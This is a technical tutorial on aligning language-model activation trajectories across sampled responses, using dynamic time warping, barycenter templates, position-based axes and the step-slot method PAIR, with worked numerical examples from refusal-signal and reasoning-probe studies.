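# Building a reference template for aligning many generated responses

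## Why a group of responses needs a common time axis

A reference template is a single sequence to which an analyst aligns every sequence in a group, to average and compare them moment by moment. *On the Existence of a Sample Mean in Dynamic Time Warping Spaces* (Jain and Schultz, 2016) traces the first work on averaging sequences that run at different speeds to speech recognition in the 1970s. Language models raise the same problem, because their responses differ in length and pace. A model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt yields a different response on almost every run. A researcher who wants to know what usually happens inside the model as it answers a given prompt therefore has to look at a group of responses together.

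For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation. The researcher picks one layer, keeps its vector h(t) for each generated token t, and stacks the vectors in order. A response of T tokens gives a matrix with T rows and d columns, called its activation trajectory, which records the model's internal state at that layer. With T = 300 and d = 4,096, the matrix holds about 1.2 million numbers. A second response of 420 tokens gives a matrix with 420 rows, so the researcher can't even subtract one matrix from the other.

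Researchers often reduce each row to a single number, such as its projection on a refusal direction, which is a direction in activation space that separates requests a model tends to refuse from harmless ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) finds this direction with a recipe by Arditi and colleagues. The recipe records the activation at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful mean, and scales the difference to length 1, giving a vector r. The signal at token t is then s(t) = r · h(t). Because the recipe uses only one position at the end of the prompt, applying the direction to every later token needs a separate check.

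### Averaging by token number

The obvious way to average a group of signals is by token number, averaging the first values of all the responses, then the second values, and so on. Suppose the signal jumps once in each of two responses, for example where the model declines the request. In response a, the jump comes at the second token. Response b opens with two more tokens of preamble, so its jump comes at the fourth.

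| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average contains two jumps, although each response contains only one. The jump at token 2 has half height because it averages a's event with b's preamble. The jump at token 4 has full height only because a has already ended, so the last two values of the "average" come from b alone.

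The distortion is harder to spot with fifty responses. If the jump occurs at different positions between tokens 10 and 60, the average shows a low, wide hump, which a reader could easily mistake for a weak, gradual rise even though every response has a sharp one. The far end of the curve reflects only the responses long enough to reach it.

Misalignment also increases the spread around the average. *Diffeomorphic Temporal Alignment Nets for Time-series Joint Alignment and Averaging* (2025) illustrates this with principal component analysis, a method that describes data by a few main patterns of variation around the mean. When signals are out of step, subtracting the mean sequence leaves more variance at each time step, and the analysis needs more components to account for it. At token 2 above, a and b differ by a full unit, which an analyst would record as a difference in the strength of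 the event, although the responses differ only in its timing.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with language models in *TRACER*. They trained a model to play the customer in customer-service conversations, sampled eight simulated conversations per input, and compared each with one real conversation, using a score for the customer's intent at every turn. They point out that a turn-by-turn comparison can penalise a simulated customer whose intent changes in the same way as the real customer's but at a different pace, so they used dynamic time warping. This is the same failure as in the table, but they compared conversational turns using the model's output, so their result does not cover activations.

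### Dynamic time warping on the two traces

Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two sequences, which may differ in length, by finding the order-preserving match with the smallest total distance between paired elements. The definitions here come from time-series analysis and apply to any numerical sequence.

DTW starts from a local cost for every pair of positions. For sequences a of length m and b of length n, a common choice is the squared difference c(i, j) = (a(i) − b(j))². A warping path is a list of matched index pairs that satisfies what Jain and Schultz call the boundary condition and the step condition. The boundary condition requires the path to begin at (1, 1) and end at (m, n). The step condition requires each step to advance the first index by one, the second by one, or both. The match therefore never runs backwards or skips a token, though one token can be matched to several tokens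 in the other sequence.

Even the 3 × 5 grid of the example admits 41 such paths, and the number explodes with length. DTW avoids listing them by filling in a grid with one row per element of a and one column per element of b. The cell D(i, j) holds the cost of the cheapest path from the start to the pair (i, j). A path can enter a cell only from the one above it, the one to its left or the one diagonally above and to the left, so D(i, j) is the local cost c(i, j) plus the smallest value among those three neighbours.

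The calculation begins with D(1, 1) = c(1, 1), and cells in the first row or column have only one neighbour to draw on. For the two traces the completed grid looks like this, with the best path in bold:

| | b(1) = 0 | b(2) = 0 | b(3) = 0 | b(4) = 1 | b(5) = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a(1) = 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| a(2) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| a(3) = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

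In the cell for a(2) and b(4), both values are 1, so the local cost is 0. The neighbour with the lowest value is the diagonal one, also 0. The bottom-right cell holds the total cost, and the DTW distance is its square root, here 0. Tracing back from that cell, each time to the neighbour that supplied the minimum, recovers the path, which in forward order is (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,4), (3,5). The path matches a's single opening zero to all three of b's and pairs the two jumps. Averaging the matched values gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which has one jump at full height.

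Two different sequences can have a DTW distance of 0 because the distance can miss how long a flat stretch lasts. *Exact Mean Computation in Dynamic Time Warping Spaces* (Brill, Fluschnik and colleagues, 2017) proved that deleting a repeated value from a series never raises its DTW distance to any other series, and deleting b's repeated zeros leaves a. If the length of the preamble matters, that information is in the warping path. Chen and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for length differences because DTW alone did not require the simulated conversations to be about as long as the real ones.

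DTW also returns a path for any two sequences, related or not. In *Estimating the Reliability of Dynamic Time Warping Alignments Using Circumstantial Evidence*, Pratapneni, Yuan and Tsai (2026) show two recordings of one piece in which the performers play different cadenzas, or solo passages. The path continues through the cadenzas, even though nothing there matches. To detect such stretches, they realign short sections with the end points left free and check whether the path moves. On 19 test sets that they built from recordings of Chopin mazurkas, this check separated reliable from unreliable stretches with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The evidence is from audio, but DTW faces the same problem when one response contains a long digression that the other lacks.

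### Why pairwise alignment does not settle the group case

Aligning every pair in a group of N responses takes N(N−1)/2 alignments, or 1,225 for fifty responses. A computer can handle that many, but combining them is difficult.

*Pairwise Dynamic Time Warping for Event Data* (2012) notes that aligning two sequences establishes which values correspond, but not at what time to place them. For example, if an alignment path matches moment 2 in one response to moment 4 in another, it doesn't determine whether the shared event belongs at moment 2, moment 4 or somewhere between.

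Worse, the paths may contradict one another. Arribas-Gil and Matias (2016), in *A time warping approach to multiple sequence alignment*, a study of biological sequences, state the condition that a group alignment has to meet: following the match from X to Y and then from Y to Z must lead to the same place as the match from X to Z. Separate DTW runs carry no such guarantee. Take

- X = (0, 3, 0)
- Y = (0, 3, 0, 2, 0)
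- Z = (0, 2, 0, 3, 0)

DTW matches X's peak to Y's first peak because their heights agree. Between Y and Z, the path with the smallest total distance pairs first peak with first and second with second, and each pair adds a distance of 1. Matching the two peaks of height 3 instead would match both smaller peaks to zeros, adding 4 for each. Aligning X to Z through Y therefore puts X's peak on Z's first peak, at position 2, while aligning them directly puts it on the second, at position 4. Each of the three paths is the best for its pair, but no single time axis is consistent with all three.

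Some questions can be answered even if the alignment paths contradict each other. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) compares signals measured along machine-written texts with the same signals along 50 human-written ones. It aligns each machine text with every human text separately, divides each alignment cost by the average length of the two sequences, and averages the 50 results. The paths don't need to agree because the output is only one score per text. Finding *when* the signal rises across a group, however, requires a time axis that all its members share.

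DTW could in principle align the whole group at once by searching for a path through a grid with one dimension per response. *Pairwise Dynamic Time Warping for Event Data* gives the computing time as proportional to ℓⁿ for n sequences of length ℓ. Eight responses of 500 tokens would need a grid of about 4 × 10²¹ cells.

### One template, N alignments

A template replaces the N(N−1)/2 pairwise paths with N alignments, one from each response to a common sequence. Write φᵢ for the time warp of response i, an increasing function that maps the response's own clock to the template's. To get from response i to response j, go up to the template and down again: φⱼ⁻¹ ∘ φᵢ, where the function on the right applies first. Chaining through j on the way to a third response k gives

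φₖ⁻¹ ∘ φⱼ ∘ φⱼ⁻¹ ∘ φᵢ = φₖ⁻¹ ∘ φᵢ

which is the direct match from i to k. (A DTW path can match one token to several, so in practice the identity holds only up to such ties.) The contradiction in the X, Y, Z example cannot arise. This is consistency by construction, however, and no evidence that the matches are right. A poor template produces alignments that agree with each other perfectly well.

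Pairwise alignments can also produce a common axis without a template chosen in advance. Arribas-Gil and Matias align each sequence with all the others and use the median of those alignments to estimate its warp to an unobserved common ancestor. They avoid aligning to a template because the result depends heavily on which template is picked, and they describe their method as fast but rather rough in accuracy.

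What would the ideal template be? For plain numbers, the arithmetic mean is the value with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. Carrying that property over to sequences x₁, …, x_N gives the objective

F(z) = Σᵢ DTW(z, xᵢ)²

A sequence z that minimizes F is called a barycenter, or Fréchet mean, of the group. Jain and Schultz proved that one exists under the usual DTW distances, and that there may be several. For the traces a and b, F is 0 at (0, 1, 0), at (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and at every other sequence with one jump of height 1 and at least one zero on each side, so all of these are barycenters. They all contain one jump, but minimizing F does not determine the length of the preamble, so the spacing of events on a template is partly a convention.

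A barycenter is also hard to compute. Averaging two series along their best warping path does not always give one, and Brill and colleagues found a counterexample with four values in each series. For (1, 4, 2, 3) and (4, 2, 4, 5), the average along the path is (2.5, 4, 2, 3.5, 4), with F = 7, but the shorter sequence (2.5, 4, 2, 4) has F = 6.5. For groups, Bulteau, Froese and Niedermeier (2018) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Consensus Problems on Circular Strings and Time Series* that the problem is NP-hard even when the input series contain only zeros and ones. This means that an algorithm that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The exact algorithm of Brill and colleagues has a worst-case bound of roughly 10⁴⁹ operations for eight responses of 500 tokens. In practice, a template for a group of realistic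 size is therefore an approximation, and whoever builds one has to settle three questions.

The first choice is where the template comes from. It can be a fixed axis, such as the fraction of the response completed; one of the responses, such as the medoid, which has the smallest total distance to the others; or a sequence computed from the whole group. Schultz and Jain (2017), in *Nonsmooth Analysis and Subgradient Methods for Averaging in Dynamic Time Warping Spaces*, observe that the average depends on which reference series is chosen, but that no natural criterion exists for choosing one.

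An analyst can align the responses to the template once, or refine the template by replacing it with the average of the aligned responses and aligning again. Speech researchers used the repeated approach in the 1970s, and DTW barycenter averaging (DBA) uses it today. In the repeated schemes that Schultz and Jain review, the template's length never changes, so the starting template determines the length of the final one, however many rounds are run.

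Some of the structure in an aligned average can come from the template or from the fitting, an effect known as template bias. The template's length alone can cause it. Jain and Schultz give an example with two three-point series, one with a peak and the other with a valley. The best three-point template captures neither properly, but the best four-point template captures both.

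## Choosing the signal, the unit of time and the distance

Before building a template, an analyst has to choose which signal to read from the activation trajectory, how much text counts as one step, and how to measure the distance between two steps. These choices determine DTW's local cost c(i, j), so analysts who choose differently can get different alignments from the same responses.

### Full vectors, components or one projection

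Using the full activation vector as the signal discards the least information. The usual local cost for vectors is the squared Euclidean distance, which sums the squared differences over all dimensions. The dimensions with the largest numerical range therefore count most. If 4,093 of 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other three have a standard deviation of 50, the expected squared distance between two unrelated vectors is proportional to the sum of the variances, 4,093 + 3 × 2,500 = 11,593. The three dimensions contribute 65% of it, so DTW will mostly align those three, whether or not they matter to the question.

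Standardising subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every dimension the same weight. The mean and standard deviation should be computed from all the responses pooled, because standardising each response separately makes the small fluctuations of a response in which nothing happens as large as a real jump in another. Even with pooled values, dimensions that carry only noise get as much weight as informative ones.

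Cosine distance, 1 − x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors of length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − x·y), so cosine and squared Euclidean distance give the same DTW path. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) uses cosine as its main distance to study how nearby trajectories diverge inside a language model. Jaca and colleagues argue that cosine suits activations because the model's normalisation layers remove each vector's length before it enters the next block.

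Large dimensions can still dominate cosine distance. The vectors (50, 1, 0) and (50, 0, 1) have a cosine distance of 0.0004, although they differ in both small coordinates. Subtracting the shared 50 from each first coordinate raises the distance to 1.

Keeping only a few principal components takes less computation. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected about 9,800 trajectories from eight language models and found that 40 components captured about half of the variance. This greatly reduces the thousands of original dimensions, but principal component analysis ranks directions by variance rather than relevance, so a refusal signal that varies little could easily fall in the discarded half. Dimensions with large scales also dominate the components unless the analyst standardises the data first.

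A single projection reduces each step to one number with a known meaning, such as the refusal signal or a probe score (the output of a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations). But DTW can't distinguish events that give the same number. If the signal rises both when the model declines and when it adds a safety warning, DTW may match a refusal in one response to a warning in another.

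A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't act on. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Probes identified the type of instruction from late layers with over 99% accuracy, yet the models used the instruction only when the scene left the goal unclear. Aligning responses on a probe's score would therefore match them by what the model represents, which may differ from what drives its output.

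Aligning responses on one projection lines up the peaks in that projection, so a sharp peak in the aligned average is weak evidence of a shared event unless it also appears in signals that were not used for the alignment.

The choice of layer also matters. Jaca and colleagues plotted which moments of a trajectory lay close to one another. In the first layer they found mostly isolated points, much as in random data. Deeper layers showed blocks, where the trajectory stayed in one region, and short diagonal lines, where it briefly retraced an earlier stretch. DTW needs this continuity to find a meaningful path, which favours later layers. But they generated these texts by always taking the most probable token. When they sampled tokens at random, as is usual for a group of responses, a related measure of structure in the last layer broke down.

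### One shared path or one path per dimension

When each step has more than one number, such as a refusal signal and a hedging signal for each token, DTW can find a single warping path for the whole vector or a separate path for each dimension.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response a, refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response a, hedging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
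| Response b, refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Response b, hedging | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate paths align both the refusal peaks and the hedging peaks perfectly, so the total distance is 0, even though response a refuses before it hedges and response b does the opposite. A shared path can match only one of the two events, because matching both would require moving backwards through one of the responses. The other event is left unmatched in each response, which makes the total distance 2.

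Separate paths can also produce a template whose vector at a given moment combines values from different moments, and the model may never have been in that combined state. A shared path is therefore safer for activations, where the vector at one token is a single state. Separate paths make sense for signals whose relative timing doesn't matter.

Software may make the choice without the user noticing. R Documentation's *DTW Barycenter Averaging*, the manual page for a widely available averaging function, lists separate paths as the default and describes the shared version as faster but "not necessarily more correct".

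### Tokens, windows and sentences

Comparing single tokens gives the finest timing but the most noise. Jaca and colleagues measured this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1,536 numbers per activation. They made a tiny change to the numerical encoding of a prompt, generated a response from each version, and tracked the distance between the two trajectories. The distance fluctuated strongly from token to token. Comparing windows of several tokens progressively smoothed the curve, and sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise whole sentences) gave a much less noisy curve even without windows. Jaca and colleagues used windows of 16 tokens to estimate how fast trajectories diverge, and got similar results with 8 and 32.

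They show the difference in noise in plots for a pair of trajectories but give no number for it. The comparison also changes both the unit of time and the model. The sentence embeddings came from a separate model that reads the finished text and was trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Some of the smoothness may therefore come from that model, and averaging the original model's activations over a sentence might not give as smooth a curve.

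Carson and Reisizadeh did use activations, taking the final-layer vector at each sentence boundary. The change from one sentence to the next was orders of magnitude larger than the change from one token to the next. They attribute this to shifts in meaning between sentences and mostly syntactic variation between tokens. Some of the difference is expected, since more text separates two sentence boundaries than two tokens. Using sentences as the unit also leaves DTW very little to align, since their data contain about 40,000 transitions across 9,800 trajectories, or roughly four per response.

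Averaging over windows reduces noise but blurs short events. If the noise at each token is independent, averaging 16 tokens divides its standard deviation by 4. But a jump of height 1 that lasts for one token becomes a plateau of height 1/16, spread over 16 windows. Windows therefore suit states that last for many tokens. Sentences are more natural units of text, but with them an event can be located only to within a sentence, and lists, code and formulas often have no clear sentence boundaries.

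### Length and the DTW distance

The raw DTW distance is a sum over matched pairs, so it tends to grow with length. If each pair contributes its absolute difference, two 300-token responses that differ by 0.1 at each of 300 matched pairs have a distance of 30. Two 30-token responses that differ by 0.5 at each of 30 matched pairs have a distance of 15, so they look closer even though they differ five times as much at every pair.

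Dividing by a length corrects for this, but researchers divide by different lengths. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which compares preset patterns with how fast people open up in conversation, divides by the number of matched pairs on the path. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) measures how stored information about a user changes a model's reasoning. It represents each reasoning step as a symbol and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The score stays between 0 and 1 because a path with that many pairs always exists and each pair adds at most 1 to the total distance.

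*Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* divides the DTW distance by the average length of the two sequences. It uses a variant of DTW that counts the cost of a diagonal step twice. A diagonal step therefore weighs as much as the two single steps it replaces, so all paths between the same two sequences have the same total weight. The paper also repeats the comparison without the division, which is an easy way to check how much a result depends on it.

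In all of these cases the division comes after DTW has found the path, so it doesn't change the alignment of any given pair. It does change which responses look close to each other, which affects the choice of medoid. It also affects the barycenter, because without the division long responses tend to contribute more to the objective F.

*MOSS-ChatV* (2025) shows that an uncorrected distance can be badly misleading. The paper trained a model to reason about videos and rewarded it for a low DTW distance to an annotated chain of reasoning. Very short outputs had the lowest distance, so the model learned to give little more than the answer. The paper then replaced standard DTW with subsequence DTW, which can match the annotated chain to part of a longer response, and response lengths settled into a stable range.

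Normalisation doesn't solve every problem with length. Grant and colleagues recorded a robot-control model's activations during one task (the source) and injected them while the model attempted another (the destination). They then checked whether the robot's path was more like its normal movement in the source task or the destination task, once using DTW on the gripper's positions and once using the cosine similarity of the movement commands at each step.

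| Task set | Episodes | Closer to source by DTW | Closer to source by cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 270 | 90.7% | 98.9% |
| Spatial | 44 | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Long tasks | 24 | 45.8% | 95.8% |

On the long tasks, the two measures give very different results. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the injection often cutting an episode short and making it look artificially close to the shorter destination path. However, they had already divided their DTW distance by the length of the warping path.

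Dividing by the number of matched pairs may not help. Suppose, for example, that the source moves through positions 1, 2, …, 10, and an injected run copies it exactly but stops at 5. DTW has to match the run's last position to each of the source's remaining positions, which gives a total distance of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 over 10 pairs, or 1.5 per pair. The distance from the run to a destination path that stays at position 3 for five steps is only 6 over 5 pairs, or 1.2 per pair. With or without the division, the run is closer to the destination path than to the source it copied.

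The robot result comes from 24 episodes of position data, not activations. But the same problem can occur with any response cut off by its token limit. Leaving the end point of the match free removes the penalty for the missing part, but it also removes the penalty for a complete response that never reaches the later event.

### Computing cost and the band

DTW fills one table cell for every pair of steps, so aligning two 2,000-token responses token by token takes a table of 4 million cells. Aligning 32 responses to one 2,000-token template takes 32 tables, while aligning all pairs takes 496. Computing the distance between the two steps in each cell takes about 4,096 multiplications for a full 4,096-component vector, 40 for 40 components and one for a single projection.

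Longer units quickly reduce the number of cells because both sides of the table shrink. If each response has 100 sentences, a table has 10,000 cells, which is 400 times fewer.

The analyst can also restrict the path to a band around the diagonal. The standard version, the Sakoe–Chiba band, allows a match between positions i and j only if |i − j| ≤ w (described in a robotics paper, *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, by Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025). For two sequences of length n, this leaves (2w + 1)n − w(w + 1) cells.

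| Unit and band | Cells per table | 32 responses to one template | All 496 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens, no band | 4,000,000 | 128 million | 1.98 billion |
| 2,000 tokens, w = 100 | 391,900 | 12.5 million | 194 million |
| 100 sentences, no band | 10,000 | 320,000 | 4.96 million |
| 100 sentences, w = 10 | 1,990 | 63,680 | 987,040 |

Repeated alignment multiplies these numbers. The averaging function in R Documentation runs for up to 20 rounds by default, so the group in the first row would need up to 640 tables and 2.56 billion cells.

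A band also changes the result. As Pathak and colleagues note, it prevents extreme warps, such as one token matched to half of the other response. But with w = 100, DTW can't match a refusal at token 50 to one at token 400, and it will match each to something else without warning.

A band can also be too narrow for responses of unequal length. The path has to end at the last token of both responses, so a band of 100 leaves no valid path when the lengths are 2,000 and 1,500. The analyst can widen the band to at least 500, or define it by the fraction of each response completed, so that it runs from corner to corner of the table for any two lengths.

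## Templates based on token position, relative progress and step markers

An analyst can avoid the computation DTW requires by fixing the template's time axis in advance, for example by counting tokens from the start or end of the response, or by using the fraction of the response completed. The time warp φᵢ then depends only on the response's length, not on the signal, so the alignment can't create a peak by lining up random fluctuations. But it also can't correct for a response that reaches an event unusually early or late.

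This example uses three responses of 100, 200 and 400 tokens. Each has an opening event at token 5, another event halfway through, and a closing event 5 tokens before the last token. The table gives the position of each event.

| Axis | Opening event | Halfway event | Closing event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens from the start | 5, 5, 5 | 50, 100, 200 | 95, 195, 395 |
| Tokens back from the end | 95, 195, 395 | 50, 100, 200 | 5, 5, 5 |
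| Relative progress | 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 95%, 97.5%, 98.75% |

The average is sharp only where the three numbers agree.

### Counting from the start

Counting tokens from the start works well for events near the beginning of a response, such as a refusal in the first sentence. Later events blur because their positions vary more across responses, as in the earlier example of fifty responses.

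Late positions also contain only the long responses, which can create a false trend. Suppose five responses have 100 tokens each and a constant signal of 0.8, while five others have 300 tokens each and a constant signal of 0.2. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after token 100, although the signal doesn't change within any response.

Short responses can also differ in kind from longer ones. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, analysed 22 maths problems with 256 responses each. On two of them, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the correct ones because the model had answered early without reasoning. On such a problem, an average by token position would mix failures and successes at early positions and contain almost only successes at later ones.

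Plotting how many responses contribute at each token shows how the number falls as shorter responses end. The analyst can also stop the curve at the length of the shortest response, but this discards all later events. Another option is to average only the long responses from token 1, which keeps the group constant but describes only those responses.

### Counting back from the end

The end can be the better anchor when a signal changes sharply there, as a safety signal does in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025). Yin and colleagues trained a probe to estimate from an activation how likely a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, is to refuse. On harmful prompts, this refusal score rose during the reasoning in poorly aligned models, levelled off, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal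 cliff. Well-aligned models showed little or no cliff.

Counting tokens from the start would scatter the cliffs across the axis, so their average would look like a gradual decline. Yin and colleagues instead rescaled every trace to run from 0 to 100. One point on that scale covers 2 tokens of a 200-token trace but 50 tokens of a 5,000-token trace. The scale shows that the drop comes at the end, because every trace ends at 100, but it can't show whether the drop begins at the same token each time. Averaging the tokens within each point would also shrink the cliff. A drop lasting 5 tokens would lower the last point of the 5,000-token trace by only a tenth of the drop's full height.

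Counting back from the end lines up these cliffs token by token, because they occur in a fixed sequence of tokens that closes the reasoning. But every response has the same text there, so any signal that depends on those tokens will line up too. Yin and colleagues have some evidence that the cliff isn't just a response to the closing tokens, since it appeared on harmful prompts but not on benign ones, although those tokens were the same.

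They also used the end of each trace as an anchor without aligning the rest. For each example, they subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau score, then chose the 700 training examples with the largest differences. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on those examples cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 32% to 5%. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples cut it to 2.5%.

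The analyst has to decide what counts as the end of a response. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compares reasoning models, most of which mark the end of their thinking explicitly, with ordinary models that don't. For the ordinary models, it ends the trajectory at the first sign of an answer, such as the first block of code. A response that hits its token limit has no natural end, so counting back from its last token would align unfinished reasoning with other responses' conclusions.

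### Relative progress

Aligning responses by relative progress keeps every response in the average at every position and lines up their starts and ends. It does not correct for differences in relative pace within the responses, so the same event stays misaligned if it occurs at 30% in one response and 60% in another.

To put responses on a relative-progress axis, the analyst usually reads each signal at a fixed number of evenly spaced points, interpolating between neighbouring tokens. This can miss short events. With 100 points, the points in a 5,000-token response are about 50 tokens apart, and each uses at most two tokens, so an event lasting one token has only about a 4% chance of affecting the curve. Averaging all the tokens between points includes every token but makes a short event look smaller.

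*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) uses interpolation to compare correct and incorrect responses. It measures how far the activation moves from one token to the next, averages these distances at each relative position separately for correct and incorrect responses, and subtracts one average from the other. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, the activations moved more in correct responses, and the difference was concentrated near the end.

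Length alone could produce a late difference of this kind. Furuya and Tanimura note that reasoning models tend to write shorter traces on problems they solve. Suppose the activations move strongly in the last 50 tokens of every response, and that correct responses have 1,000 tokens and incorrect ones 4,000. The activations would then move strongly throughout the last 5% of a correct response (50 tokens), but in only a quarter of the last 5% of an incorrect one (200 tokens). The comparison would therefore show a late difference even though all the responses end the same way.

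Furuya and Tanimura controlled for length by comparing responses of similar length on a set of maths problems. Their score for movement over a whole response still predicted correctness, so length probably does not explain the whole effect. However, the check covered only a single score per response, not the timing of the difference.

### Steps and the PAIR method

Step markers, such as "Step 2" or "Next", align responses by the structure of their text. Counting tokens from the start of each step gives a sharper average of events that occur whenever the model decides what to do next. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's uncertainty about its next token by position within each action. The uncertainty peaked at the first tokens of an action and then declined. Averaging by position in the whole response would blur these peaks, because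 actions start at different tokens. Meng and colleagues measured the model's output probabilities, so their result doesn't show whether activations peak in a similar way.

Aligning responses by step number assumes that step 2 has the same role in every response. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong et al., 2026) points out that step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. Its method, PAIR (Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning), therefore places steps by relative progress.

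He and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from each of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition maths) and one logic task from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They labelled each response correct or incorrect by its final answer.

A set of rules then finds the step markers, which can be numbered steps, words such as "First" and "Next", or short headings. If a response has at least two numbered steps, the rules ignore the weaker markers inside them. The activation for each step is the final-layer activation averaged over the four tokens just before the next step begins. For the last step, the average is over the four tokens before the conclusion, which typically opens with a word such as "therefore".

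The template has K slots, where K is the most common number of steps in the training responses. In a response with L steps, step j goes to slot

b = 1 + round( (j − 1)(K − 1) / max(L − 1, 1) )

With K = 5 and L = 3, the fraction is 0 for the first step, 1 × 4 / 2 = 2 for the second and 2 × 4 / 2 = 4 for the third. The three steps therefore fill slots 1, 3 and 5, leaving slots 2 and 4 empty.

| Steps in the response | Slots filled when K = 5 |
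| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 |

A middle slot may therefore represent only some of the responses, as late token positions do. If a response has only one step, that step goes into slot 1, even though it is also the last step. With nine steps and K = 5, four of the nine values to be rounded end in .5, so the slots for those steps depend on how the software rounds halves.

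Within each slot, PAIR matches activations from correct responses with activations from incorrect responses to the same question, and learns a direction that scores the correct ones higher. It does not average the responses into one sequence. He and colleagues also tested these directions by adding them to activations during generation. The formula uses only the number of steps, so PAIR can still misalign content. If setup takes up the first three steps of one response but only the first step of another, PAIR will compare setup with calculation in slot 3.

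### How much the PAIR results depend on alignment

Before testing PAIR, He and colleagues tested a standard correctness probe, which predicts from an activation whether the final answer will be right. They took the activations 15% of the way through each response. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct response a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. They calculated it across all questions and then only among responses to the same question. The averages over the four models were:

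| Benchmark | Across questions | Within a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Both columns use the same relative position, so this drop measures how much the probe relies on question identity, not the effect of alignment. The probe can do well across questions by detecting which ones are easy, but that information doesn't help distinguish between responses to the same question, and the probe has little other signal to use.

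A separate experiment compared absolute, normalised and phase-aligned positions by how well a scorer ranked responses to the same question. The absolute version read the third step, the normalised version the step nearest 80% of the way through, and PAIR its last slot. He and colleagues also included a probe on the tokens just before the answer. Averaging their AUROCs over the four models gives:

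| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute step | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Normalised step | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Just before the answer | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PAIR, last slot | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

PAIR has the highest average on all three benchmarks, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. He and colleagues trained PAIR on pairs of responses to the same question, but trained the other three scorers on one response per question, labelled correct or incorrect. The scorers also use different parts of the response. PAIR's last slot mostly contains the final step, so its score depends little on how the method places the middle steps.

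The normalised scorer did better than the absolute scorer, which had the same kind of training, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But it also scored a later part of most responses, where correct and incorrect ones are easier to tell apart, and the absolute scorer skipped any response without a fourth step marker. Testing the axis itself would mean training the same pairwise scorer on each axis and comparing the two at similar distances from the end of the response.

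He and colleagues also measured how well activations from the same step or slot cluster together, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Grouping by step number gave 0.36, and by PAIR slot 0.53. But they did the first grouping across questions and the second within each question, so some of the improvement may come from holding the question fixed.

### Length, token budget and difficulty

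A common axis doesn't remove the effects of length on the signal. Gjølbye and colleagues studied directness, the straight-line distance between the first and last activations divided by the length of the path between them. Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they are longer. A random walk of T unit steps ends about √T from its start, so its directness is about 1/√T, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400.

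They compared six reasoning models with matched ordinary models on 500 Codeforces programming problems, 500 MATH problems and 500 logic problems. They ran each problem five times per model and estimated its difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. To correct for length, they fitted directness as a function of the logarithm of response length and kept the residuals.

On the Codeforces problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models went from −0.73 to +0.41 after correcting for length. Trajectories on harder problems were more direct for their length, although they had seemed more wandering before the correction. The corrected median for the matched ordinary models was −0.04.

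| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Ordinary models, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codeforces | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
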